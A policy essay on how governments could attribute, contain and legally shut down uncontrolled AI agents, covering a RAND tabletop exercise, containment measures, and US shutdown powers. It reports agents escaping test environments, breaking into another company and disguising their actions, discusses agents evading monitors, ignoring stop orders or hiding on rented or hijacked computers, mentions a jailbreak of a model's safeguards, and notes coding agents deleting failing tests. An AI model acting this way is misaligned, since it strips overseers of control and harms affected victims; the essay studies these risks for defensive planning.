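RAND used a role-play exercise, Robot Insurgency, to test how officials might respond to an attack before they knew who was behind it. In the exercise, the United States suffers a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. Participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, which brings together the president's most senior security officials, and had to recommend a course of action to the president. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux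 et al., 2025) describes four runs over two months from the spring of 2025, each with different participants. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation.

| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
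| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

The government participants included former deputy secretaries, and RAND invited people from the defense, state, treasury and commerce departments and the intelligence agencies.

In the first turn, the cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. It targeted self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible.

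The second turn was set a week later. Participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems around the world and begun to take over factories. They did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

In every run, the first turn became an argument about who had done it, and in particular whether China was involved. Participants wanted three quite different responses depending on the answer:

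- If China had done it, they saw an act of war. They wanted an assertive response that would also forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists had done it, they might need a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
- If a runaway agent had done it, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agent spread further.

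The United States could not do all of these at once. It would be very hard to mobilize forces against China while asking Chinese officials to cooperate closely on their networks. A wrong choice early on could also rule out the better option, since China would have little reason to help a country that had just threatened it.

Participants therefore named three no-regret actions, which they would take whatever the origin of the attack. They would strengthen the cyber defenses of critical infrastructure and military assets, including military communications. They would also isolate data centers that the attacker might have compromised, and plan how to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles.

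However, participants in all four runs wanted to know what further attacks might come, and they said that uncertainty about this would make them favor more aggressive action, even if it was disruptive.

They also found that the government they were playing lacked much of what it needed. Smith and colleagues list seven missing capabilities:

- shutting down selected robots, vehicles and control systems, together with the companies that make and run them
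- analyzing an unfamiliar AI system quickly enough to establish who owned it and whether the attack was an accident
- deterring other states from taking advantage of the crisis
- counterattacking a runaway agent
- communicating securely if the agent had compromised ordinary networks
- switching to backup systems for essential services such as finance, food and health care
- talking to China about a runaway agent through a back channel set up beforehand

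The second item is especially awkward because the government would depend on AI companies for the skills and on network owners for information about the agent's behavior.

Participants also wanted five playbooks for officials to follow in a crisis. These would cover messages to the public, rapid international cooperation, the shutdown of vulnerable infrastructure, continued AI research for defense during an attack, and rules of engagement for an opponent unlike any the country had faced. Participants could not agree on what to tell the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

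The exercise is weak evidence of how a real crisis would go. Two-thirds of the fifty participants were analysts, and RAND had sought people who worked on AI or were interested in it. RAND changed the scenario slightly between runs, and its analysts drew the findings from notes of the discussions. Everyone played an American official, so the exercise cannot show how China would have reacted to a mobilization or an offer of help. RAND also deliberately wrote the scenario around a loss of control, so the fact that participants took that possibility seriously does not make it more likely.

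The scenario was also easier than a real crisis might be, because participants got a firm answer after a week, while investigators of the anthrax letters worked for years. But the main finding does not depend on the number of players or their expertise. Confronting China and asking for its help would conflict in a real crisis for the same reasons.

### What a mistake would cost, and what waiting would cost

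A small example shows when no-regret measures should come first. All the numbers in it are invented.

An attack is under way, and officials think there is a 50% chance that a rival state is responsible, a 30% chance that a criminal group is, and a 20% chance that a runaway agent is. Investigators need ten days to identify the attacker for certain, and then the right response ends the attack. Until then, the attack does 10 points of damage a day. Protective measures cause a one-time loss of 15 points and reduce the damage to 4 points a day, whoever is attacking.

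Officials could also retaliate against the rival state at once. If the rival is guilty, the attack stops immediately. If it is innocent, the government loses 400 points for starting a needless conflict and losing a partner, and the attack continues until the ten days are over. A government that retaliates would presumably also protect itself, so the table includes the protective measures in that option.

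| First move | Cost if the rival state did it (50%) | Cost if a criminal group did it (30%) | Cost if a runaway agent did it (20%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for proof | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Protect and retaliate | 15 | 455 | 455 | 235 |
| Protect, then wait for proof | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |

Protecting first is best here, even though the rival state is the most likely culprit. The measures save 6 points a day, so they make up for their initial loss after two and a half days. If officials expect proof sooner than that, they should wait for it.

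Retaliation is the better first move only if officials are more than about 91% sure that the rival state is guilty, whereas the threshold would be 80% without any protective measures. Good defenses let a government demand stronger proof before it retaliates because they make each day of investigation less harmful.

The threshold for retaliating would drop from 91% to 50% if the attack were ten times as destructive or the investigation took ten times as long. RAND's participants were therefore not irrational to become more aggressive when they feared more attacks. This also means that governments are most likely to act on a guess in response to the worst attacks.

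However, the example favors retaliation by assuming that it works instantly and that a guilty state does not hit back. With the original numbers, if the guilty state's counterattack did even 40 points of damage, retaliating would never be the best first move, no matter how sure officials were of its guilt.

The protective measures are also worth taking only if, with these numbers, their expense and disruption total no more than 60 points. Fixing known flaws in a power company's software would usually meet that limit, but isolating a data center that several hospitals depend on might not. RAND's participants counted isolating compromised data centers as a no-regret action, yet they also admitted that they did not know the wider effects of the emergency steps they wanted. A government should work out these effects in advance for each system, because some of the steps may do more harm than good.

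### Does "the agent did it" become an excuse?

Once governments accept that an attack may be an accident, guilty parties can use that as an excuse. A company could blame its agent for harm caused by the company's own carelessness, and a state could deliberately send an agent into a rival's power grid and then claim that the agent had escaped.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI is an early test for companies. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's experimental agents repeatedly escaped containment and launched unauthorized attacks, according to *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta blames the Hugging Face breach on the company's lack of safeguards, according to *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026). The state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, and seeks damages and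 an injunction. Its case does not depend on whether anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack. Bonta compared the company to a car or toy maker, which must not build or test something dangerous without proper safeguards.

OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. This may be true, but it is a weak defense, because it is harder for a company to claim that it could not have foreseen a danger when that danger is well known.

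The legal scholar Jaemin Lee thinks it is still an open question whether states can be held responsible for the actions of AI systems. He argues that these systems may eventually exceed human control to the point where it would be problematic to hold an owner responsible for actions the owner neither knew of nor controlled. A reply in Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that the existing rules are enough to make a state responsible, directly or indirectly. The reply is more convincing, because people decide to build an agent, switch off its safeguards and connect it to a network, and they can be careless at each step. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* traces responsibility back to the development or purchase of a system, when a state may already fail to ensure that the system complies with international law.

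The claim that an AI agent attacked by accident is most dangerous if governments treat intent and liability as one question. Governments need to know the intent behind an attack to decide whether to retaliate, and a genuine accident should count heavily against retaliation. But they can decide who should stop the agent, help the victim and pay for the damage without knowing the intent. A government can accept that nobody meant to attack it and still expect compensation. If it makes this clear beforehand, falsely claiming an accident will at least be expensive.

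A government's claim that an agent escaped can also be partly tested. The government can hand over the agent's instructions and transcripts, and let outsiders question the people who ran it. An intelligence service could forge some of this evidence, and an honest government might withhold it to protect secrets, so neither sharing nor refusing would prove anything by itself. The pattern of victims may be better evidence. An agent that is really out of control has no particular reason to spare its own country, and the company that OpenAI's agents attacked in July was American. If a state's supposedly escaped agents only ever attacked its rivals' power grids, other governments should eventually stop believing that they had escaped.

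*Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes responsibility for harm from AI among the subjects that the two countries should discuss. Setting the penalty for an accident will be difficult. Companies and governments will have little reason to prevent accidents if the penalty is too low, and little reason to admit to them if it is as high as the penalty for a deliberate attack.

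## How could an uncontrolled AI agent be stopped?

Officials can stop an agent before they know who is to blame for it. The narrowest measures are ordinary computer maintenance, such as ending a program, canceling a password or disconnecting a machine. Wider measures affect other people's machines, so they need more cooperation and do more damage.

| Measure | What it requires | Who must cooperate | Likely speed | What it breaks |
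|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the run | Knowing which agents are involved | The operator | Seconds to minutes | The agent's task and anything that depends on it |
| Revoke its credentials | A list of every key the agent can use | The operator and each service that accepts the keys | Minutes for known keys, days for unknown ones | Other programs that use the same keys |
| Isolate a machine or data center | Knowing where the agent runs | The owner of the site | Minutes for a machine, hours or longer for a data center | Everything else that runs there |
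| Have cloud and network providers block it | An account, address or pattern of traffic to block | Several companies, perhaps in several countries | Hours to days | Legitimate use that looks similar |
| Disrupt whole networks | Control of infrastructure in many countries | Governments and network companies worldwide | Unknown, possibly a day or more | Payments, public safety, traffic control and much else |

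The speeds are rough estimates, measured from the moment someone decides to act. On July 19, OpenAI's responders made that decision about five and a half hours after the alert.

### Ending the run

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* points out that an order to stop does little if the agent can still use its tools. The data scientist Rumman Chowdhury, quoted in Zee News' *AI goes rogue?*, says that systems trained to complete goals may sometimes treat such an order as an obstacle. An operator should therefore have an external way to cut off the harness that works whether or not the model obeys.

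In their October practices, the US agencies advise developers to shut down affected runs automatically and pause similar agents, according to National Law Review. They also want shutdown policies for when monitoring fails or someone tampers with it, The Vanguard USA reports. Operators might then stop an agent simply because they could no longer see what it was doing. Monitoring tools often break for mundane reasons, so this would interrupt a lot of harmless work. But the agencies wrote mainly for developers testing unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, and interrupting a test does little harm.

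Pausing similar agents is hard because the operator has to know everything it is running. OpenAI needed nine days to find the last of its research models in July. Homeland Security News Wire recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organization orders an agent to stop and then checks that it has ceased all activity and can no longer reach any system. Organizations should run the drill on groups of agents, because testing them one at a time can miss what they do together.

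Stopping an agent that people rely on is more disruptive. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* notes that a shutdown could interrupt critical services, and that it may be unclear whether the software's vendor or the customer should order it. For instance, a hospital that lets an agent schedule its operations needs staff who can still schedule them by hand.

### Revoking credentials

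Participants at NIST's May 2026 workshop on managing AI incidents warned that isolating a single computer may not contain an agent with access to many tools and connected services, according to ExecutiveGov. They called for more attention to "authorization-scoped containment", which draws the boundary around everything the agent has permission to use.

Suppose a company's purchasing agent runs on one server but holds keys to the accounting system, the email service and twenty suppliers' websites. Disconnecting the server stops that copy of the agent, but any copy running elsewhere with the same keys can keep placing orders until somebody revokes the keys.

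To revoke an agent's credentials quickly, the operator needs a list of them. Saul (2026), who runs the team that helps Amazon's cloud customers with security incidents, advised the workshop's participants to catalog each system's keys, service accounts and access tokens before anything goes wrong. The list should include arrangements under which one service automatically trusts another. IT Brew quotes security specialists who would give each agent its own identity, so that an operator can revoke one agent's access without affecting the rest. People will hesitate to cancel a key that ten programs share, because canceling it stops all ten.

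The operator often can't do this alone. When OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files, only Hugging Face could cancel them.

The security executive writing in TechRadar criticizes the US agencies for telling developers to monitor the model, the harness, the host and the network, but not the accounts and tokens through which an agent acts. This is a fair criticism of their monitoring advice, but the agencies do tell developers to revoke any credentials an agent has accessed. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions that they also drew on a government report about protecting identity tokens.

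Chowdhury thinks that calls for a big off switch distract from the more basic problem of companies giving agents tools and credentials they do not need. She is right that an agent with three credentials is much easier to contain than one with three hundred. Giving agents fewer credentials would have helped less in July, when OpenAI's agents obtained credentials that nobody had given them.

### Isolating a machine or a data center

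Isolating a single computer is routine work for a security team, but it can disrupt operations if the computer does something important. Saul recommends that organizations prepare a decision tree that covers which systems they can isolate without breaking their own operations and what harm could result from doing nothing. The US agencies advise operators to rebuild the affected systems afterwards and remove anything that could let the agent return.

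Shutting down a whole data center is harder, especially if its owner does not cooperate. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the US could quickly and lawfully stop an agent by cutting off its electricity. Even with clear legal authority, officials would have to find where the agent was running. They would then have to deal with on-site backup power, which kept data centers running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection.

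Cutting power from the grid is a weak fallback, because a cooperative owner can turn the machines off and an uncooperative one may have generators. Colgan and colleagues think officials would most want a power shutdown against a moderately dangerous system running on hardware they could identify. A less dangerous system would hardly justify the disruption, and a more dangerous one might no longer be in a single place.

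### Asking cloud and network providers to block it

An agent may also be running on computers that its operator does not control, because the agent has rented them or broken into them. A cloud company could then suspend the account, or a network company could block the traffic. ExecutiveGov reports that these and other vendors may have both the technical records and the ability to make repairs. Participants in NIST's workshop wanted contracts to specify in advance how quickly a vendor must give notice and what evidence it must hand over.

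Contracts help only the parties to them, so many victims, like Services Australia, will have to depend on a provider's goodwill or on a government that can make the provider act.

A provider can suspend a known account quickly. If it knows only roughly what the agent's traffic looks like, it will either miss some of that traffic or block innocent customers. Shutting down an entire cloud region removes the need to identify the traffic but may cause much wider harm. Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) mentions one security company's faulty update that grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world in 2024.

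All these measures work better the sooner someone notices the agent. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it, and that firewalls and malware detection may not be enough.

### Could the United States act against an agent worldwide?

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, considers an AI system that is spreading around the world and about to cause a catastrophe. It covers three options, chosen because they might have global reach and the United States might be able to carry them out quickly on its own: electromagnetic pulses, an internet shutdown and specialized AI tools.

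The first option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth to damage electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong electromagnetic pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Buildings would weaken the pulse, and large data centers may be especially well shielded. The explosions could also wreck the power grids that people would need to fight back, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that this may not be a viable option. If officials knew where the system was running, they would do better to cut power to that site or region.

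Shutting down the internet would be less violent, but it would disrupt payments, traffic control, public safety and industrial machinery. Vermeer examined three ways of doing it:

- The big network companies could stop exchanging traffic. The US government would need control of nearly all of them at once, and most are probably outside the United States.
- The 12 organizations that run the top level of the internet's address book could switch it off. Nine are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so this is the more feasible approach. But copies of the address book would keep most websites reachable for about a day, and a capable AI system might not need it.
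- Workers could disconnect the places where networks meet. There are over 1,000 of these, along with more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, and Vermeer thinks this would slow traffic rather than stop it.

None of these would remove the AI system from the machines it was already on. People would have to do that separately and coordinate the work without the internet.

The third option is to send other AI against the rogue system. One kind of tool would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue system needed. Another would hunt the system down and delete it. Vermeer considers such tools more likely to work than the other two options, but they do not exist yet. A hunter might also need as much independence as its target to win, and the government would then risk losing control of a second system. But the government could give the hunter whole data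 centers, while the rogue system would have to scavenge for computing power.

He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop a system that has already spread worldwide, so he puts more weight on prevention and on plans that governments make with their partners before a crisis. This is one analyst's preliminary assessment, and some uncertainties, such as how well real buildings would protect electronics, are practically impossible to resolve in advance. The assessment also deliberately excludes local measures, such as cutting power to a data center or dividing up a network. His conclusion is a good reason to prepare those measures, but it does not justify assuming that nothing would work.

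### When regaining control is costly, and when it is impossible

Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's study before publication, has proposed a way to match the response to the emergency. His scheme covers only loss of control in the narrow sense, and it separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible.

If regaining control is impossible, a response plan is useless. Only measures taken beforehand can help, by ensuring that recovery would still be possible, though very costly. One of Gruetzemacher's examples is a robot that stops working unless a system under human control regularly renews its permission, with the check built into the hardware so that software cannot override it. Another is a power station with a physical off switch that no cyberattack can disable and that two people must reset together. These measures rely on physical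 and mathematical limits that apply to any system, however intelligent, instead of on outwitting it.

If regaining control is extremely difficult, governments need plans to contain the system, remove the threat and recover. Gruetzemacher divides these cases into accidental and adversarial ones.

An accident might involve many AI systems interacting too fast for people to follow, for example by competing for electricity until supplies run short. One proposal is to use circuit breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges already halt trading this way when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when a reading passes a safe limit. Governments could introduce similar devices for AI now with fairly little political opposition.

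In an adversarial case, an AI system deliberately undermines human control and adapts to whatever people do. Officials would escalate in steps, each requiring more senior approval than the last, and keep every measure in place until they had confirmed that the threat was gone. This response requires legal powers that are politically much harder to create.

Both kinds of response have three classes of severity. Class 0 disrupts at most one data center. Class 1 restricts important infrastructure, for instance by closing cloud regions or disrupting networks. Class 2 shuts down power and production on a large scale. Everything OpenAI and Hugging Face did in July would fall into Class 0.

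The July attack also shows how hard it can be to tell accidental cases from adversarial ones. It looked accidental in that the agents weren't seeking power and nobody had planned their cooperation, but they also deliberately broke into another company and disguised what they were doing, as an adversary would. Gruetzemacher's scheme doesn't cover detection and verification, which he acknowledges as a limitation. This is a serious gap because responders have to recognize which kind of case they face before they can choose the matching response.

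His rule for moving up a class also needs adjusting. He suggests that officials take a measure once the incident has done roughly as much damage as the measure itself would do. This works for an incident that grows slowly. But suppose the damage doubles every hour, and a network shutdown would cost $10 billion and take three hours to carry out. If officials waited until the damage reached $10 billion, it would be $80 billion by the time the shutdown took effect. To stop it at $10 billion, they would have to give the order at $1.25 billion. They should therefore compare the cost of a shutdown with the damage it would prevent, although in practice they will know neither figure precisely.

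Gruetzemacher wants circuit breakers to disconnect systems by default if anything compromises the breakers. That is safer if a dangerous AI system is behind the interference, but an ordinary saboteur could also cause an outage by attacking a breaker. A water company would need a way to run its pumps by hand before it installed a breaker.

Gruetzemacher's second kind of investment is in food and medicine reserves and backup power supplies, which would make shutdowns less harmful. Leaders are more likely to order a necessary shutdown if they know that people will still eat and hospitals will still function. He suggests starting with food, since researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, though he says no state has acted on their work. He also hopes that good preparation would deter an AI system from trying to take control. This hope is much more speculative,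 because it assumes the system would weigh its chances as a cautious human enemy might. The reserves would be worth having anyway, since they help just as much after a storm or an ordinary cyberattack.

### Stopping the agent or keeping the evidence

Responders want to stop an agent at once, but investigators want to know what it was doing and why. These goals conflict only in part. Stopping the agent does not delete the model, whose weights are stored separately, but it may destroy the contents of the computer's memory and any temporary machines the agent was using.

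Besides the weights and computing environments, the US agencies advise developers to keep intermediate versions of a model in training, network logs, and records of actions the agent attempted but its controls rejected. These records are easy to discard because the actions did no harm, but they may be the best evidence of what the agent was trying to do. The agencies also want unalterable, time-stamped logs detailed enough to reconstruct each step, since investigators may not be able to reproduce the incident.

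The agencies also recommend that developers use each computing environment only once where possible, which stops an agent from leaving anything behind for the next run. But evidence then disappears with the environment unless the developer copies it out continuously. Developers should set up this copying before the run starts, since there will be no time to do it during an incident.

With good logs stored elsewhere, responders can cut off the agent's access first, copy what is left, and only then wipe and rebuild. Without those logs, officials will be tempted to let the agent run a little longer to learn more, but this is rarely justified if outsiders are at risk.

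Victims should keep records too. The TechRadar article advises companies to store their own system logs where an agent cannot reach them, and to check any account an agent gives of its actions. The US agencies want people to verify the key facts, with additional checks by AI models from a different family. The investigators of the July attack could not fully meet that standard because they relied on one of the models that had taken part.

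Keeping records and model weights for investigators creates risks. MeriTalk reports that participants in NIST's workshop pointed out that records of prompts, answers and tool use may contain sensitive information. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile the new practices with their privacy duties and deletion schedules before an incident. A developer that keeps a dangerous model's weights for investigators also has to protect the weights from theft.

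### When is it safe to restart?

OpenAI restarted its tests too soon in July, and agents were back on the internet by the next day. The US agencies now recommend several checks before a restart. Developers should confirm that monitoring and shutdown mechanisms work, rebuild from verified copies of the model, harness and settings, and fix or report every weakness the agent used. They should also test whether the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions. Senior leaders should restart only if they are satisfied with the remaining risk, and the developer should record the decision and that risk in writing.

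The replay is probably the most useful of these checks, because a control can pass a general inspection and still miss the behavior that caused the incident. But the replay tests only for what happened last time, and an agent that is blocked from using one method may try another, so passing it is a minimum requirement.

If the incident happened during training, a developer that penalizes the model whenever a monitor catches it may teach the model to evade the monitor instead of avoiding the forbidden behavior. The agencies therefore want recovery procedures that neither reinforce the original behavior nor make later misbehavior harder to detect.

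After a larger emergency, nobody could replay everything. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting systems in a "safe mode" for diagnosis until officials can confirm that the threat is gone. But an adversarial system might have left dormant copies of itself, and a clean inspection would not rule them out. The surest approach would be to replace the affected computers and networks. He doubts that any government would do this unless the damage had been close to existential. That seems reasonable, since it could mean keeping networks off for months because of a copy that might not exist.

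### Does costly hardware keep agents stoppable?

Some people argue that an AI agent can always be stopped because it needs physical equipment. The most capable models run on large numbers of expensive chips, which use a lot of power and belong to companies that governments can find. Gruetzemacher makes a version of this argument by listing an AI system's "survival dependencies", such as data centers and electricity.

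Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, replies that the agent does not need its developer's equipment. It could rent computers from another company or break into someone else's. Gulf News quotes him as saying that there would then be "no one to turn you off", because whoever was paying for the computers might not know the agent was there. By Gruetzemacher's own account, an AI system could survive locally with only some of the dependencies, and officials might have to disrupt infrastructure indiscriminately if they could not tell which machines it was using.

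No escape of this kind is publicly known so far. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes full escape, which was still hypothetical in October, from agents breaking into other systems or out of their own test environments, both of which have happened. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. Skeptics quoted by Gulf News blame this summer's incidents on lax security and see no sign of AI systems with their own agenda. They may be right, but an agent without its own agenda might still end up on someone else's computers if its task were easier to finish there.

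The hardware argument is strongest for the largest models. An agent that needs many specialized chips has few places to hide, and a customer or cloud company will probably notice the missing capacity or the bill. The agent could spread itself across thousands of home computers, but Gruetzemacher expects this would make it very slow. This trade-off between power and concealment will become less severe as smaller models become more capable, because an agent will then need less hardware to do the same damage.

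## Who has the authority to order a shutdown or cut off access?

In July, OpenAI's staff shut down the agents that had attacked Hugging Face, and nobody had to order them to. A government needs legal authority when a company refuses to act or disputes the danger. The United States, the European Union, China and the United Kingdom each have powers they could use in an emergency, but lawmakers wrote most of them for other purposes.

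| Government | What it can order today | What it can only request or has yet to enact |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Licenses for foreign nationals' access to a model, on disputed legal grounds; court orders | A general emergency shutdown; testing before release |
| European Union | Access to a model for evaluation; its restriction, withdrawal or recall from the EU market, backed by fines | An immediate halt to a model that a company runs only internally or outside the EU |
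| China | Suspension of AI services that break its rules; temporary limits on communications in an area | Detailed procedures for preventing and detecting AI emergencies |
| United Kingdom | Temporary emergency regulations, if the danger is serious enough | Access to unreleased models for testing |

### Existing American powers

The 2016 US National Cyber Incident Response Plan divides responsibility among three lead agencies. The FBI investigates and pursues the attacker, CISA helps victims protect and repair their systems, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates intelligence. The plan creates no new powers. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to disconnect a system, but it can only advise a private company to do so.

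The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president block transactions involving foreign interests if he declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. An American company's agent running on American servers hardly fits that description. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the act also bars controls on "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably qualify.

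The Defense Production Act, which Congress has to renew periodically, lets the president require companies to put defense orders first and lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. A president might use it to obtain computing power or engineers for the response. Using it to switch off a model would be hard to justify.

Colgan and colleagues consider the courts the realistic route to a shutdown if companies do not act voluntarily. A useful precedent is from 2021, when a federal court in Texas allowed the FBI to remove hackers' backdoors from hundreds of private mail servers. A judge can act quickly, but the government has to identify the machines it wants to reach and present some evidence.

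### The June 2026 suspension

The US government has already forced one company to withdraw its best models without using any of these powers. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it for cyber defense.

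Researchers at Amazon then bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Sacks described the bypass as enabling a working cyber weapon.

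At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a license before any foreign national could use either of two Anthropic models. The requirement applied to foreign nationals abroad, in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so within hours it cut off everyone's access to both models, including that of Americans, whom the order did not cover. Its other models stayed available.

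The suspension especially frustrated cybersecurity companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). These companies use such models to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them, and Anthropic had been planning to give more of them access. Rozenshtein adds that barring foreign staff could have kept out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

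On June 26 the government let a group of US organizations use Mythos again. On June 30 it withdrew the license requirement for both models, ending what Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls an 18-day standoff. Fable returned worldwide the next day.

Anthropic had made several concessions by then. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick warnings about serious bypasses and computing power for testing.

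The suspension probably did not keep a dangerous capability away from anyone. Anthropic says that every other model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic has an interest in this finding, but the government has not published evidence against it.

### Was the order lawful?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a license for a particular export. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Rozenshtein, this was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

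The letter cited two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other concerns military-intelligence users from specific countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, which makes it a questionable basis for denying access to a Canadian programmer.

The main legal question is whether letting someone use a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if it "releases" the technology. Sending someone the model's weights would probably count as a release. But Fable users see only the model's answers, and the Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The House of Representatives evidently saw a gap in these rules, because in January it passed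 a bill to extend export controls to remote access.

The government's best reply is that access makes distillation possible. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that the export rules exclude the machine-readable form of a program from the ban on sharing with foreigners inside the country, even though a skilled person can sometimes recover the original code from it. If the possibility of recovering the code does not count as a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should.

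A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, but the government lifted the order a week later. Rozenshtein considers the order's legal basis plausible, and the essay's doubts about access inside the United States seem well founded. Either way, export law is a poor tool for stopping an agent. It governs who may receive a technology, so it would have given officials no clear way to halt the tests OpenAI was running on its own computers in July. It led to a complete shutdown in June only because Anthropic couldn't tell its users apart.

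Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, told Congress in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required. S&P Global (2026) reports that ordinary license applications also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments. Skipping that step saves time in an emergency, but those three departments then have no chance to catch a mistake.

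The episode has changed what a government request means. President Trump's executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary system for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before wider release. The order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. But Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the resulting system de facto licensing. The administration had not published its framework when he wrote in October.

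### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on July 23 that would create an explicit shutdown power. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from answering, cut off users, and shut the model down. It would apply only to companies that offered others a system whose training would cost over $100 million at market prices for computing, and that earned at least $500 million from that system the year before.

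The secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of CISA, could issue an emergency order after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. The secretary would first have to determine that one of four things had happened:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- unintended conduct by the system that killed at least 10 people or did at least $100 million in economic damage
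- the system hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The order would have to be proportionate, so it might suspend a few accounts or shut down the whole model. The company would carry it out, preserve the weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which CISA would then check. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* stresses that the government would not get its own kill switch or direct access to a developer's servers.

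A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours. The secretary would have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. A request for reconsideration would not suspend the order, which makes sense in an emergency. However, the bill sets no expiry date for an order and does not require the secretary to lift it once the danger has passed.

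The trigger is both too broad and too narrow. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program is arguably pursuing a goal nobody intended, and this happens often. A secretary who wanted a reason to act against a company could probably find one most weeks, and only the proportionality rule would limit the response.

But the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* notes that the Hugging Face breach began during such a test, which used an unreleased OpenAI model. The Medicare intrusion also happened during an internal evaluation, so the bill may not cover either of the summer's two best-documented incidents. A government lawyer could argue that the Hugging Face test stopped being controlled once the agents were inside another company's servers. Congress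 could easily amend the exclusion so that it ends when an agent reaches an outsider's system.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-highest post, wants to pass it before the new Congress convenes in January, because its sponsors would then have to introduce it again. Democrats will control the new Congress, and mandatory kill switches have support in both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But Trump could veto the bill. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has resisted anything that might hinder the industry.

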